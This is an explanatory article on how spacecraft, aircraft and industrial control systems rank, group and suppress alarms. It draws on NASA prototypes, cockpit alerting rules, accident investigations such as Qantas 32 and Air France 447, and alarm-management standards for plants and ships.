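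The date Vista-II went into service at Mission Control is uncertain. Horvitz and Barry give 1993, but Barry and colleagues describe it as still being tested before certification, in a paper that cites another paper submitted to a 1994 conference. Certification may have come at the very end of 1993, or controllers may have used the program before it was certified. Horvitz and Barry only forecast that Vista-III would be certified, which doesn't establish that anyone used it during a mission.

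The evidence that Vista helped is thin. Horvitz and colleagues report that the propulsion team reviewed Vista-I enthusiastically. Barry and colleagues say that Vista-II's probabilities and utilities worked "extremely well" in rigorous tests, but give no figures. Horvitz and Barry found experts and trainees enthusiastic. None of the three papers compares the speed or accuracy of controllers' decisions with and without Vista. The people reporting Vista's success had built it, and Barry, a propulsion specialist at Mission Control, had supplied the expert knowledge for the first network.

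### SELMON

Vista relied on experts to supply many probabilities and utilities. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed SELMON, short for selective monitoring, which took much of its knowledge from past data. SELMON scored each sensor by how much attention it deserved and ranked the sensors by score whenever new readings arrived.

Doyle, Chien and colleagues, in *Attention Focussing and Anomaly Detection in Real-time Systems Monitoring*, explain the scoring. One component, surprise, is high when a reading is rare for a sensor that is usually predictable. The program divides a sensor's possible values into K ranges and records the fraction of time, f, that the sensor has spent in each. For a reading in range i,

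surprise = (1 − entropy / log K) × (1 − fᵢ)

Entropy, the sum of −f × log f over all the ranges, measures how unpredictable the sensor's readings are. Suppose there are 20 ranges, and a sensor spends 95 percent of its time in one of them and 5 percent in another. A reading in the second range scores 0.89. If the sensor instead spends 5 percent of its time in each of the 20 ranges, every reading is just as rare but scores zero, because no reading is more surprising than any other.

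Other components checked whether a sensor was in alarm or soon would be, and measured how far its reading was from the value a simulation predicted. SELMON also simulated the effects of a change in each reading, and gave a higher score to changes likely to set off many further alarms quickly. The score for an existing alarm decreased over time, so a sensor that stayed in alarm would not hold the operator's attention indefinitely.

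Doyle and colleagues tested SELMON on recordings from a water-recycling system for a planned space station. An expert had identified the critical sensors in each of a series of abnormal episodes. SELMON placed the critical sensor among the top seven of 13 in 87.1 percent of cases. The paper gives the rate expected by chance as 46.2 percent, but seven out of 13 is 53.8 percent. SELMON still did much better than chance overall, though its rate was only 47.5 percent in two of the episodes. Doyle and colleagues concluded that it was not yet good enough for operational use.

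SELMON did better in a later test, which also made a more useful comparison, with ordinary alarm limits. Doyle's *Attention Focusing and Anomaly Detection in Systems Monitoring* reports that SELMON ranked critical sensors in the top half 95.1 percent of the time, while alarm limits picked them out 76.3 percent of the time. In one episode, a heater failed and a pressure that normally rose and fell became steady. The pressure stayed within its permitted range, so a fixed limit could not have caught the change. But ranking a sensor in the top half is an easy target when there are only 13 sensors, and on a spacecraft with thousands, an operator would still have half of them to read. Both tests also measured agreement with an expert's choices, not whether operators made better decisions.

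SELMON could also flag trouble that its designers had not anticipated. In recordings of simulated Shuttle thruster leaks, it marked a helium tank's temperature as abnormal, although its model contained no link between the leak and that temperature. The leak had in fact caused a valve to close, which changed the volume of the gas and so its temperature. In the same recordings, SELMON flagged a reading that was wrong only because of a known flaw in the simulator. To tell these two cases apart, an operator would need to know why each sensor had moved up the list. Doyle and colleagues had recognised this problem earlier and warned that just giving operators less raw data could be a step in the wrong direction.

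By the time of Doyle's paper, controllers at Johnson Space Center, the home of Mission Control, had access to a working prototype of SELMON, and its early applications were in propulsion, heating and mechanical systems. The Vista team was also testing SELMON's scores as evidence for its own networks.

### Controllers who filter for one another

Mission Control's most established filter was made up of people. For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods (1999) observed controllers for more than 130 hours during four missions and 27 simulations. A voice loop is an audio channel that many people can listen to at once. About 16 controllers sat in the front room, each responsible for one part of the Shuttle, and specialists supported them from back rooms. Mission STS-76 had 164 loops.

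Each controller usually monitored at least four voice loops: the flight director's loop, the link with the astronauts, a loop for talking to the back room and a conference loop shared with related teams. Controllers could listen to any loop but were allowed to speak on only some of them. They turned up the volume on the loops that mattered most at the time, a simple form of prioritisation.

During the launch of STS-76, a back-room specialist noticed that the Shuttle was losing hydraulic fluid. The specialist and the front-room controller separately estimated the rate, compared their figures on their own voice loop and settled on about 0.3 to 0.6 percent a minute. The front-room controller then reported a hydraulic leak to the flight director, without going through the readings behind it. Other controllers heard the report and knew that only a leak of 1 percent a minute or more would call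 for aborting the ascent. The controller responsible for the booster engines waited for a pause in the discussion of the leak before reporting routine good news.

Many controllers then started listening to the hydraulics team's loop. By the time that team recommended cutting the mission from seven days to three, the others had had time to think about how this would affect their own systems. Patterson and colleagues argue that letting every controller see every other controller's data screens would not have worked as well, because each would have had to interpret unfamiliar readings without the specialists' help.

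A spoken summary depends on the specialist's diagnosis, which may be uncertain. On another mission, STS-62, the mechanical team and other engineers considered 19 possible explanations for an unexpectedly high pressure before deciding that water had frozen in a fuel line and then thawed. The loops make such uncertainty easier to discover, since anyone can listen to the detailed discussion behind a summary. Patterson and colleagues observed an established system and explained why it seemed to work. They had no comparison group without voice loops and did not count how often controllers missed something important on one loop while listening to another.

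### Warning aids for Orion

NASA later returned to automated diagnosis for Orion, its spacecraft for carrying astronauts beyond low Earth orbit. McCann, Spirkovska and Smith argue in *Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work* that software had become good enough to help people find faults, troubleshoot them and work out their consequences in real time. The resulting Advanced Caution and Warning System shows operators what has failed and what else the failure has affected, so they don't have to work this out from separate alarms.

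According to *Advanced Caution and Warning System*, a summary of the project, the developers designed the system first for flight controllers. Astronauts in deep space would eventually need similar help on board, because messages to and from Earth would take too long. *From Diagnosis to Action* describes an addition called the Failure Response Advisor, which recommends what to do and shows how soon it must be done and why it matters. It accounts for how long a problem can wait, as Vista-I's second list of faults does.

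NASA also tested how such automation affects the people using it. *Operator Performance Evaluation of Fault Management Interfaces for Next-Generation Spacecraft* compared two designs with different levels of automation. Its abstract mentions performance benefits from the automation but doesn't give their size.

A related diagnostic prototype monitored live data before the launch of the Ares I-X test rocket in October 2009. Nothing failed in the systems it monitored, so the trial could reveal false alarms but not missed faults. *Diagnostic Models for Failure Analysis and Operations*, in Tech Briefs, reports that the prototype raised a few false alarms, mostly because one of its tools had learned what was normal from Space Shuttle data. A filter that learns from one vehicle's history can therefore raise false alarms on a new one.

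NASA tried the Advanced Caution and Warning System in a mock deep-space habitat in 2011 and 2012 and used the results to improve it. Flight controllers and astronauts later evaluated it alongside prototype Orion cockpit displays in a joint simulation, according to I-Connect007's *Orion Simulations Help Engineers Evaluate Mission Operations for Crew*, published when NASA still planned to launch Orion's first mission on its new Moon rocket in 2018. These trials all took place on the ground, so they don't show how much the system contributed to Artemis I and Artemis II.

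## How do cockpits rank warnings and hold some of them back?

Airliners have carried software that ranks and withholds warnings since the early 1980s, long before NASA tried its own on Orion. Engineers decide beforehand how urgent each message is and when to withhold it from the crew, and a computer applies those decisions in flight. The software is mostly simpler than Vista because it doesn't calculate what a reading is worth to the pilots. Boeing's version is the Engine Indicating and Crew Alerting System (EICAS), and Airbus's is Electronic Centralised Aircraft Monitoring (ECAM).

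### Three levels of urgency

The first American rule on cockpit alerts, which took effect in 1977, covered separate coloured lights. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced it in 2010 because alerts had come to combine lights, sounds, vibration and written messages. The FAA wrote the new rule to agree with the standard of EASA, the European aviation regulator. The current text, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), requires an alert to show the crew what is wrong and help them work out what to do, if anything. It also sorts alerts by how soon the crew must know and how soon they must act.

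| Level | Crew must know | Crew must act | Colour | Reaches the crew through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two senses |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Usually sight alone |

The guidance document *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010) describes one way to satisfy the rule. It ranks a further group, time-critical warnings, above all the others. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pilots don't have time to hear a general alarm and then look for a message. The alert should therefore identify the danger by itself, with its own voice message (such as "pull up") or tone, and its own sign directly in front of each pilot.

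Sounds need stricter ranking than text, because people can't follow two spoken messages at once. The FAA's guidance calls for one sound at a time. A more urgent sound should interrupt a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response, and the interrupted sound may resume afterwards if its cause is still there.

The rule also restricts using red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts, because the FAA is concerned that pilots who see these colours all the time will take longer to react to them. Weather radar is an accepted exception.

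### From a message to a checklist

Sorting alerts into three levels is not enough when ten cautions arrive together. The FAA requires that pilots have some way to find the newest or most urgent alert within a level. EICAS generally puts the newest message at the top of its level, which makes changes easy to spot. ECAM puts the most important procedure first, which shows the crew what to do next but can leave a new message out of sight further down.

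The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explains the A380's version of ECAM in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The top level of alert is red with a sound, the middle level is amber with a different sound, and the lowest is amber with no sound. When ECAM detects a fault, one screen shows the procedure and another shows the affected system, such as fuel or hydraulics. One pilot flies while the other reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. Some switches are risky enough that both pilots must identify them before using them.

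Airbus expects the crew to finish each procedure before starting the next. If something more important comes up, ECAM interrupts the current procedure and displays the new one. After the last procedure, the status page lists the equipment that no longer works and any limits on the rest of the flight. The word "MORE" at the bottom of the page means the list continues.

Boeing's later airliners link EICAS messages to electronic checklists. The wording of a message matters because pilots use it to find the right checklist. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013) recommends naming the general system first, then the part or location, then what is wrong with it, as in "HYD", "L" and "LOW". Some alerts need no checklist. Pilots know from training what to do when the autopilot disconnects, and they have no time to read instructions when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

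One failure can cause many others. A dead engine stops driving its generator and hydraulic pumps, so a simple system would raise an alert for each. The FAA allows designers to combine these alerts into a single higher-level one. This works only if the designers foresaw the connection and the software can detect the original fault. Otherwise the crew gets the separate alerts and has to work out the cause.

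### When an alert should wait

The FAA gives three reasons to hold back an alert: it could create a danger by distracting the crew or prompting them to act, it contains nothing they need, or a combined alert already covers it. The FAA calls this "inhibiting" and uses "suppressing" for silencing an alert that the crew has already received.

Much of ECAM's suppression depends on the phase of flight. The A380 has 12 phases, the first starting when someone switches on the electrical power and the last ending five minutes after the final engine shuts down. Each phase has its own list of messages to hold back. A short delay can be riskier than a long one, since a minor fault can wait through a whole take-off but a serious one can't wait five seconds. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to show, by analysis and testing, that delaying or withholding an alert does not reduce safety.

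Pilots can suppress some alerts themselves. For example, a crew landing with an unusual flap setting may need to turn off the alert it would trigger. The FAA wants a clear sign in the cockpit for as long as such an alert is off. Pilots can also clear a message they have read, but they should be able to call it back if the fault persists.

Pilots who regularly fly low may get so many unwanted terrain warnings that they make a habit of switching them off. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that the FAA warned against this habit because it can make pilots complacent and is most dangerous when the weather gets worse.

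### An engine failure during take-off

As a simplified example, suppose an A380 is moving fast along the runway when a cabin fan fails. A few seconds later, one of its four engines fails too. The aircraft is already going too fast to stop safely, so the pilots must take off.

| Moment | What happens | What the crew receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fast on the runway | A cabin fan fails | Nothing, because the fan alert can wait |
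| A few seconds later | An engine fails | An engine failure alert with light and sound |
| Almost immediately | The engine's generator and two hydraulic pumps stop | No separate sounds; the consequences join or follow the engine alert |
| Climbing under control | The pilots have time for the fault | The engine failure procedure |
| Later in the climb | The flight phase changes | The fan message, if the fan is still off |

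The fan message is accurate, but on the runway it could startle a pilot into trying to stop at a speed where stopping is more dangerous than continuing. In Horvitz and Barry's terms, the message does not help the pilot decide and takes a lot of attention.

The failed pumps can also wait, because the other engine on the same side can still supply the hydraulic system. The A380 has two of these systems, each powered by pumps on two engines. The crew needs to know about the loss before landing, but it doesn't change what they need to do in the first minute.

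This logic depends on one clear cause with familiar consequences. An accident to a real A380 broke that pattern.

### One burst engine and a long queue of messages

On November 4, 2010, Qantas Flight 32 was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board when a turbine disc in its second engine broke apart. Fragments tore through the left wing and belly and damaged about 650 wires. ECAM, the aircraft's monitoring system, first displayed a warning that the engine was overheating, then many other messages, including ones about faults in the hydraulics, electrical supply, flight controls, brakes and fuel system.

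Counts of the messages vary because sources count different things. World of Aviation cites reports of more than 50 warnings. The Airplane Geeks Podcast's *QF32 A380 Uncontained Engine Failure*, based on an interview with the captain, mentions about a hundred checklists in the air and more on the ground.

The crew decided that the aircraft was controllable and had enough fuel to stay in the air while they worked through the list. They told air traffic control they would need about 30 minutes, but the initial procedures took about 50, according to the ATSB. The aircraft landed about an hour and three quarters after the engine burst.

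The pilots largely followed the list but checked it against other evidence, though a popular version of the story says they threw it away and worked out for themselves what still functioned. ECAM showed a fault in the Yellow hydraulic system, which is powered by the engines on the right wing, although the visible damage was on the left. The pilots wondered whether ECAM had failed. They opened the engine and hydraulic pages, discussed what they saw and concluded that ECAM was probably working. Airbus later told investigators that every message matched a real condition on the aircraft.

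Even so, some accurate messages were of little use. ECAM repeatedly displayed low-oil warnings for the engine that had burst. When the crew reset the fuel management computer, procedures they had already completed reappeared. The fuel page once stayed on the screen for eight minutes while they tried to understand it.

The crew also refused to follow the list where it might have made things worse. They had started moving fuel between tanks as part of the engine failure procedure, but when more fuel messages appeared, they decided against further transfers because they no longer trusted the tanks and pipes. ECAM had no sensor that could detect a hole in the wing. One pilot walked into the cabin to look at the wing, and a passenger who also flew for Qantas pointed to the tail camera picture on the entertainment screen, which showed fuel streaming out.

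The pilots also had little attention to spare for messages that weren't on the list. Cabin crew who saw the damage called the cockpit and got no answer. The airline sent a message that it was receiving multiple failure reports, and the pilots had time only to acknowledge it. Five pilots shared the work in the cockpit instead of the usual two. The ATSB thought that two pilots would probably have responded in much the same way, but might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks.

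Suppressing messages by flight phase also had odd effects after landing. Several messages that ECAM had held back appeared once the aircraft slowed below 80 knots. Others never appeared, because the last phase begins only when all the engines have stopped, and damaged wiring kept the crew from stopping one of them. Firefighters stopped it with foam about three hours after landing.

The voice recorder kept only the last two hours and had recorded over the start of the emergency, so the ATSB had to reconstruct the order of the messages from computer data and the pilots' memories. The reconstruction can't show exactly how long each decision took, but it suggests fairly clearly that ECAM helped the crew deal with individual faults in a sensible order and that they had to work out the aircraft's overall condition themselves.

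### A stall warning that stopped during a stall

Unlike the crew of Qantas 32, who had time to spare, the crew of Air France Flight 447 had less than five minutes. On June 1, 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It fell into the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

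A pilot normally gets out of a stall by lowering the nose. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, explains in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) why the stall warning could discourage this. The warning depended on sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. These sensors need enough airflow to work properly, so if all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, the software treated the angle readings as invalid and turned the warning off to prevent false alarms.

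The designers had a sensible reason for this rule, but it meant that silence could indicate either that the aircraft wasn't stalling or that the computer could no longer detect a stall. Every valid reading during the fall showed an angle of attack of at least 35 degrees, so the aircraft was deep in a stall, yet the warning kept stopping and starting. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, which lowered the measured speed and silenced the warning.

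Suppression probably did not cause the loss of control. The warning had sounded clearly earlier, when lowering the nose could still have saved the aircraft, and none of the pilots mentioned it. The BEA thinks the later interruptions may have made it much harder for the captain, who had been resting, to understand the situation when he returned to the cockpit. By then it was almost certainly too late to recover.

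The BEA can only suggest why the pilots ignored the first long warning. They may not have noticed it among the other sounds, or they may have doubted it. At cruising height, an A330 flies with its wings only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the warning, and turbulence can set it off briefly when the crew doesn't need to do anything drastic. Crews in earlier incidents with faulty airspeed readings had also tended to dismiss it. The pilot flying may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast.

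He had little in the cockpit to correct that belief. The marker for the stall limit had disappeared from the speed display when reliable speed data was lost. The master warning light came on, but it comes on in many emergencies, so only the sound identified a stall. FAA guidance from the following year recommends that time-critical warnings have both a specific visual sign and a specific sound.

ECAM didn't show the original fault either. It reported that the autopilot had disconnected and that some automatic protections had been lost. Ranking these consequences didn't help, because no message reported that the airspeed readings disagreed, even though the computers had detected this. The messages also replaced one another quickly as their priorities changed, and reading them took attention that the pilots needed for flying.

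A second piece of automatic hiding may have misled them. The flight director, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared when its data became unreliable and returned when the data seemed usable. At times the bars indicated that the nose should be raised. The BEA points out that hiding and restoring the bars made them more believable, because pilots could take their return as proof that they were correct. Guo and Spiess's sophisticated readers make this kind of inference, but here it was dangerous because the rule for hiding the bars was less reliable than it looked.

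Flying's *the final chapter* reported that the BEA recommended a review of how stall warnings work at very low measured speeds. On a pilots' forum, a contributor writing as Owain Glyndwr (2012) noted that a newer European rule for new designs already requires a stall warning, once it has started, to continue until the wing's angle falls back to about where the warning began. Guidance from the U.S. Department of Transportation similarly gives the stall warning as an example of a sound that should repeat until the danger ends, with no way to cancel it.

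### Collision advice near the ground

A correct warning can also come with an instruction that is unsafe to follow. Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. It first issues a traffic advisory, "Traffic, traffic", which prompts pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory to climb or descend.

TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, and its spoken traffic advisories stop below about 500 feet. At low altitude, a pilot who followed an order to descend could hit the ground, and the many aircraft close together near an airport would set off frequent unwanted alerts.

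On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for them to receive a resolution advisory. A conflict alert also sounded in the control tower.

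TCAS had worked as designed. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route so close to the path of landing aircraft and for failing to act on signs of danger. It also blamed an air traffic system that relied too heavily on pilots seeing and avoiding each other.

It is still unclear whether the height limits are right. A system with more accurate positions for both aircraft might give useful advice lower down without too many false alerts. The NTSB also called for wider use of ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and could have warned both crews much earlier. An earlier warning gives pilots time to look for the other aircraft, talk to the tower or abandon the landing, so they are less likely to need a sudden manoeuvre near the ground.

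### Important notices on page eight

Pilots also have to filter information before takeoff. Aviation authorities publish notices, known as NOTAMs, about closed runways, broken lights, new obstacles and other temporary changes. A crew may receive dozens for one flight, many of them irrelevant. Unlike cockpit alerts, NOTAMs have traditionally had no clear order of urgency.

On the night of July 7, 2017, Air Canada Flight 759 was approaching San Francisco. One of the airport's two parallel runways was closed and dark. The pilots expected to see both, so they mistook the open runway for the closed one and lined up with a taxiway beside it, where four airliners were waiting to take off. Their Airbus A320 descended to about 60 feet before climbing away.

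A notice (NOTAM) of the closure was on page 8 of the crew's 27-page flight documents, and the crew received it again in a message during the flight. The NTSB concluded that neither made its importance clear enough for the pilots to review and remember it. The NTSB's chairman at the time called NOTAMs garbage that nobody pays any attention to. The NTSB asked the FAA to bring in human factors experts to find better ways to rank and present NOTAMs.

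The case shows that delivering information to operators is not enough if it is poorly prioritised. Information about the closure passed through every filter and reached the crew twice, but it was not ranked prominently enough. The pilots were also tired and the runway's lights were missing, so better ranking alone might not have prevented the mistake.

The FAA has since been replacing the computers that distribute the notices. In January 2023, a damaged file in the old system led the agency to halt departures nationwide. The replacement, the NOTAM Management Service, went into use with its first users in September 2025, and the FAA planned to move everyone else to it during 2026. More reliable distribution and better-organised data should make sorting easier, but somebody still has to decide which notices a particular crew should read first.

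### Alerting rules after the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 without EICAS. Like older versions of the 737, it used separate warning lights, and pilots looked up the matching procedure themselves. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a false reading from a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air led flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

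The same false reading also set off several alerts at once. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. In 2019 the NTSB found that when Boeing tested how pilots would respond to the unwanted nose-down movements, it had not reproduced the other alerts that a real sensor failure would set off. An alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors should have been standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

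In December 2020, Congress passed a law that would bar the FAA, after two years, from certifying a new airliner design unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. The ban would have applied to the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, the 737-7 and the 737-10. Boeing argued that giving them a different system from the rest of the family could confuse pilots who flew both. Shortly before the December 2022 deadline, Congress exempted both versions.

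Congress attached two conditions, which apply to the whole MAX family. The aircraft must have an additional, calculated estimate of the wing's angle to the oncoming air, which can help expose a faulty sensor. Pilots must also have a way to turn off a false stall or overspeed warning. This second condition seems to conflict with the lesson of Air France 447, where the warning stopped during a real stall. The additional estimate reduces the conflict by helping the crew judge whether a warning is false before they silence it.

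Airlines must fit both changes to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the FAA's approval of the 737-10. The FAA had not yet approved it at the start of 2026.

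## How do control rooms reduce a flood of alarms?

Boeing and Airbus design one alerting system for hundreds of similar aircraft, but a refinery or power station is largely a one-off, and its staff can go on adding alarms for decades. Each alarm once needed its own lamp and wiring. Adding one on a computer costs almost nothing, so an operator may be responsible for thousands. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. It often begins when one fault pushes many readings past their limits.

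### The explosion at Milford Haven

On July 24, 1994, lightning started a fire at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and the disturbance spread to a unit that made petrol from heavier oil. According to a 1997 report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the flow of oil into the unit stopped, so valves closed automatically to keep liquid in the columns. When the flow resumed, one outlet valve stayed shut although the control system showed it as open, the same kind of false indication as at Three Mile Island.

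Liquid kept entering the column but couldn't leave until it escaped through relief valves into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. There it overfilled a drum. A corroded pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the storm. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

A single shut valve like this can raise the level and pressure behind it, cut the flow to the equipment after it and fill vessels elsewhere. In an invented example, if it disturbs ten readings and each has two alarm limits, "high" and "very high", the operators get 20 alarms. If each reading wavers and rises past both limits five times, they get 100.

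In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators at Milford Haven received 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. The unit had 2,040 alarms, and 87 percent of them were high priority, so the ranking barely helped the operators decide which to handle first. HSE also criticised the screens for lacking an overview that would have helped operators notice that more liquid was entering the column than leaving it.

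Alarm floods can come even faster at sea. When the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power off Norway in 2019, about 1,000 alarms went off in ten seconds, according to an investigation report quoted in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025).

### What the standards count

Three documents set the usual benchmarks. EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British-based association of companies that own industrial plants. ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is an international one that largely follows it. The two standards give nearly the same targets for each operator's position:

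| What to count | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate over at least a month | About 6 an hour; 12 at most |
| Hours with more than 30 alarms | Less than 1% |
| Ten-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | 1% to 5% |
| Alarms that stay on for more than a day | Fewer than 5 |
| Share of alarms at each priority | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

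EEMUA 191 treats fewer than 10 alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as definitely excessive.

A plant can meet the target of six alarms an hour on average and still have a flood, since the day's 144 alarms could all arrive together. The peak rate is much harder to control than the average. Milford Haven's final rate was about 250 alarms in ten minutes, and reducing that to 10 would have meant removing 96 percent of them.

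### Does the alarm call for an action?

Companies usually start with a review called rationalisation. A team of operators and engineers goes through every alarm and writes down its likely causes, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it and what happens if nobody acts. If the operator doesn't need to do anything, the team deletes the alarm or moves the message to a log.

Many alarms do not require the operator to act. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues asked 65 ships' officers about the ten alarms they most typically encountered, and the officers said only 29 percent required action. In a survey in the late 1990s, control room operators on land put the figure at 26 percent.

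The team then sets each remaining alarm's priority from the consequence of ignoring it and the time available. Companies draw up their own rules for this, often as a matrix. Here is an invented one:

| Time left to act | Minor consequence | Serious consequence | Severe consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 minutes | No alarm | Low | Medium |
| 5 to 30 minutes | Low | Medium | High |
| Less than 5 minutes | Medium | High | High |

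Suppose a tank's level is rising by 2 centimetres a minute and an overflow would be serious. An alarm set 40 centimetres below the rim gives the operator 20 minutes to respond, so it gets medium priority. An alarm set 8 centimetres below the rim gives only four minutes, so it gets high priority. But if it takes eight minutes to send someone to close the valve, the second alarm is useless whatever its priority. The team should lower the alarm limit or fit an automatic shut-off.

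Some evidence suggests that these reviews work. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues describe a site with two pairs of similar manufacturing units. The newer units had about 40 percent more measuring and control points, but engineers had reviewed all their alarms. In steady operation, the newer units produced about one alarm every ten minutes, while the older units produced up to seven times as many. The older units also had two to three times as many bursts of more than ten alarms in ten minutes, even though only the newer ones had an emergency shutdown during the three months of recording. Newer equipment may account for part of the difference.

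### Alarms that keep coming back

A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm again and again. Engineers call this chattering. One remedy is a deadband, a gap between the value that starts an alarm and the value that clears it.

Suppose a level alarm starts above 80 percent and successive readings are 79, 81, 79.5, 80.5, 79, 81 and 77. Without a deadband, the operator gets three alarms. With a deadband of 2 points, the alarm starts at the first reading of 81 and doesn't clear until the level falls below 78, so the operator gets one.

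With a delay, the software instead waits, say, ten seconds and raises the alarm only if the reading is still too high. If each of the three peaks lasted five seconds, the operator would get no alarm. This prevents alarms from brief, harmless fluctuations, but it also gives the operator ten seconds less to respond in a real emergency. A delay that suits a slowly filling tank may be too long for a compressor.

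Fixing whatever is causing the alarm is often the better remedy. Lloyd's Register, a company that inspects and certifies ships, tested this approach at sea. Its *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analysed more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that the recordings covered over 2,000 days and that fewer than half the ships met a benchmark of fewer than 30 alarms an hour.

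Every ship's peak exceeded ten alarms in ten minutes, with the lowest at 21 and the highest at 4,691. The ten most frequent alarms made up about 39 percent of the total on average, but their share was 12 percent on one ship and 90 percent on another.

A researcher and the engineering crew on one cruise ship dealt with six of the ten most frequent alarms in seven days, and the shipowner later dealt with the other four. Some repairs were as simple as topping up a tank, but others took days of investigation. In the steam plant, for example, somebody had installed two valves the wrong way, so their controllers did the opposite of what the designers intended.

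MarineLink reports that this pilot reduced the ship's alarms by almost 50 percent over six months, but the figures in Schliemann-Haug and colleagues' paper suggest a more cautious reading. They attribute a cut of 101,925 alarms to the first six repairs and 121,600 to the rest. The total, 223,525, is almost exactly the number of times the ten alarms had sounded in the six months they analysed, which was 223,621. The reported cut is an estimate of what the repairs would have prevented if they had silenced all ten alarms completely, not a comparison of counts before and after.

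The actual reduction could still be large. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports that the same approach could cut alarms by 32 percent in seven days on a second cruise ship. But the most frequent alarms on the first ship changed from one recording period to the next, so crews need to keep checking which ones they are. They also need to repair the fault before they adjust the alarm. If the crew had only widened the steam plant's alarm limits, the valves would have stayed the wrong way round.

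### Holding alarms back

Repairs and better alarm limits reduce the everyday load, but a serious fault can still push hundreds of readings past their limits. Software can then hold back alarms that don't apply or that repeat what the operator already knows. *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024), from the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers (IOGP), lists suppressing alarms by plant state and by event among the ways to handle overload.

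Suppressing alarms by plant state, such as silencing a low-pressure alarm during start-up, depends on how accurately the software detects what the equipment is doing. At Milford Haven, a rule that relied on the false "open" signal from the valve could have suppressed the wrong alarms. Engineers can make such a rule safer by requiring several measurements to agree, such as a compressor's speed, motor current and flow.

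Other rules group alarms under the one that signals their cause. If a pump stops, for example, the resulting low-flow alarm is grouped under the pump's alarm. A "very high" level alarm can also replace the "high" alarm for the same tank. But the first alarm to arrive doesn't always come from the original fault. A slow leak in the line feeding a pump may not set off an alarm until after the pump has stopped. If the software has already attributed the low-flow alarm to the pump, the operator may not look for the leak.

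Grouping can also make it harder to notice something that should have happened but didn't. After an emergency shutdown of a reactor, all the control rods should be fully inserted within a set time. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes software that raises a new alarm if they are not. This adds an alarm, but it saves the operator from searching for a missing message among hundreds of expected ones.

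Operators can "shelve" some alarms, which hides them for a limited time, for instance while a technician replaces a broken sensor. A shelved alarm stays on a list and returns when the time runs out.

*LR* (2026), in The Maritime Executive, describes a cruder workaround that ships' engineers reported to Lloyd's Register. They silenced a chattering alarm without acknowledging it, which stopped it from sounding again. Unlike a shelved alarm, it could then stay silent even if the problem became serious. During one cruise ship's departure, observers noticed 42 alarms, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of them. The ship's system recorded 106 alarms in that time.

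### Matching a flood to earlier ones

Grouping rules, such as those that combine cockpit alerts, work only for faults that engineers foresaw. Engineers can instead use machine learning to look for patterns in recorded floods. In 2013 Cheng, Izadi and Chen adapted a method that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. Their program lines up two floods and scores how well the alarms match, allowing for extra alarms and for small changes in the order of alarms that arrive close together.

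In a simplified, invented example, each matching alarm adds 2 points and each extra alarm subtracts 1. A new flood begins with high level, high pressure and low flow. A past flood caused by a stuck valve has the same three alarms in the same order, plus one extra, and scores 5. A past flood caused by a power failure shares only one alarm and scores 2. The computer therefore suggests a stuck valve as the cause.

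Waiting for more alarms usually makes it easier to match a new flood to a past one reliably, but it leaves the operator less time. A plant may also have few recordings of serious faults, and even fewer with a confirmed cause. If the fault is new, a program that always chooses the most similar past flood will suggest the wrong cause. Designers can let the program answer "no match" when every similarity score is low, but a new fault may begin like a familiar one and score high.

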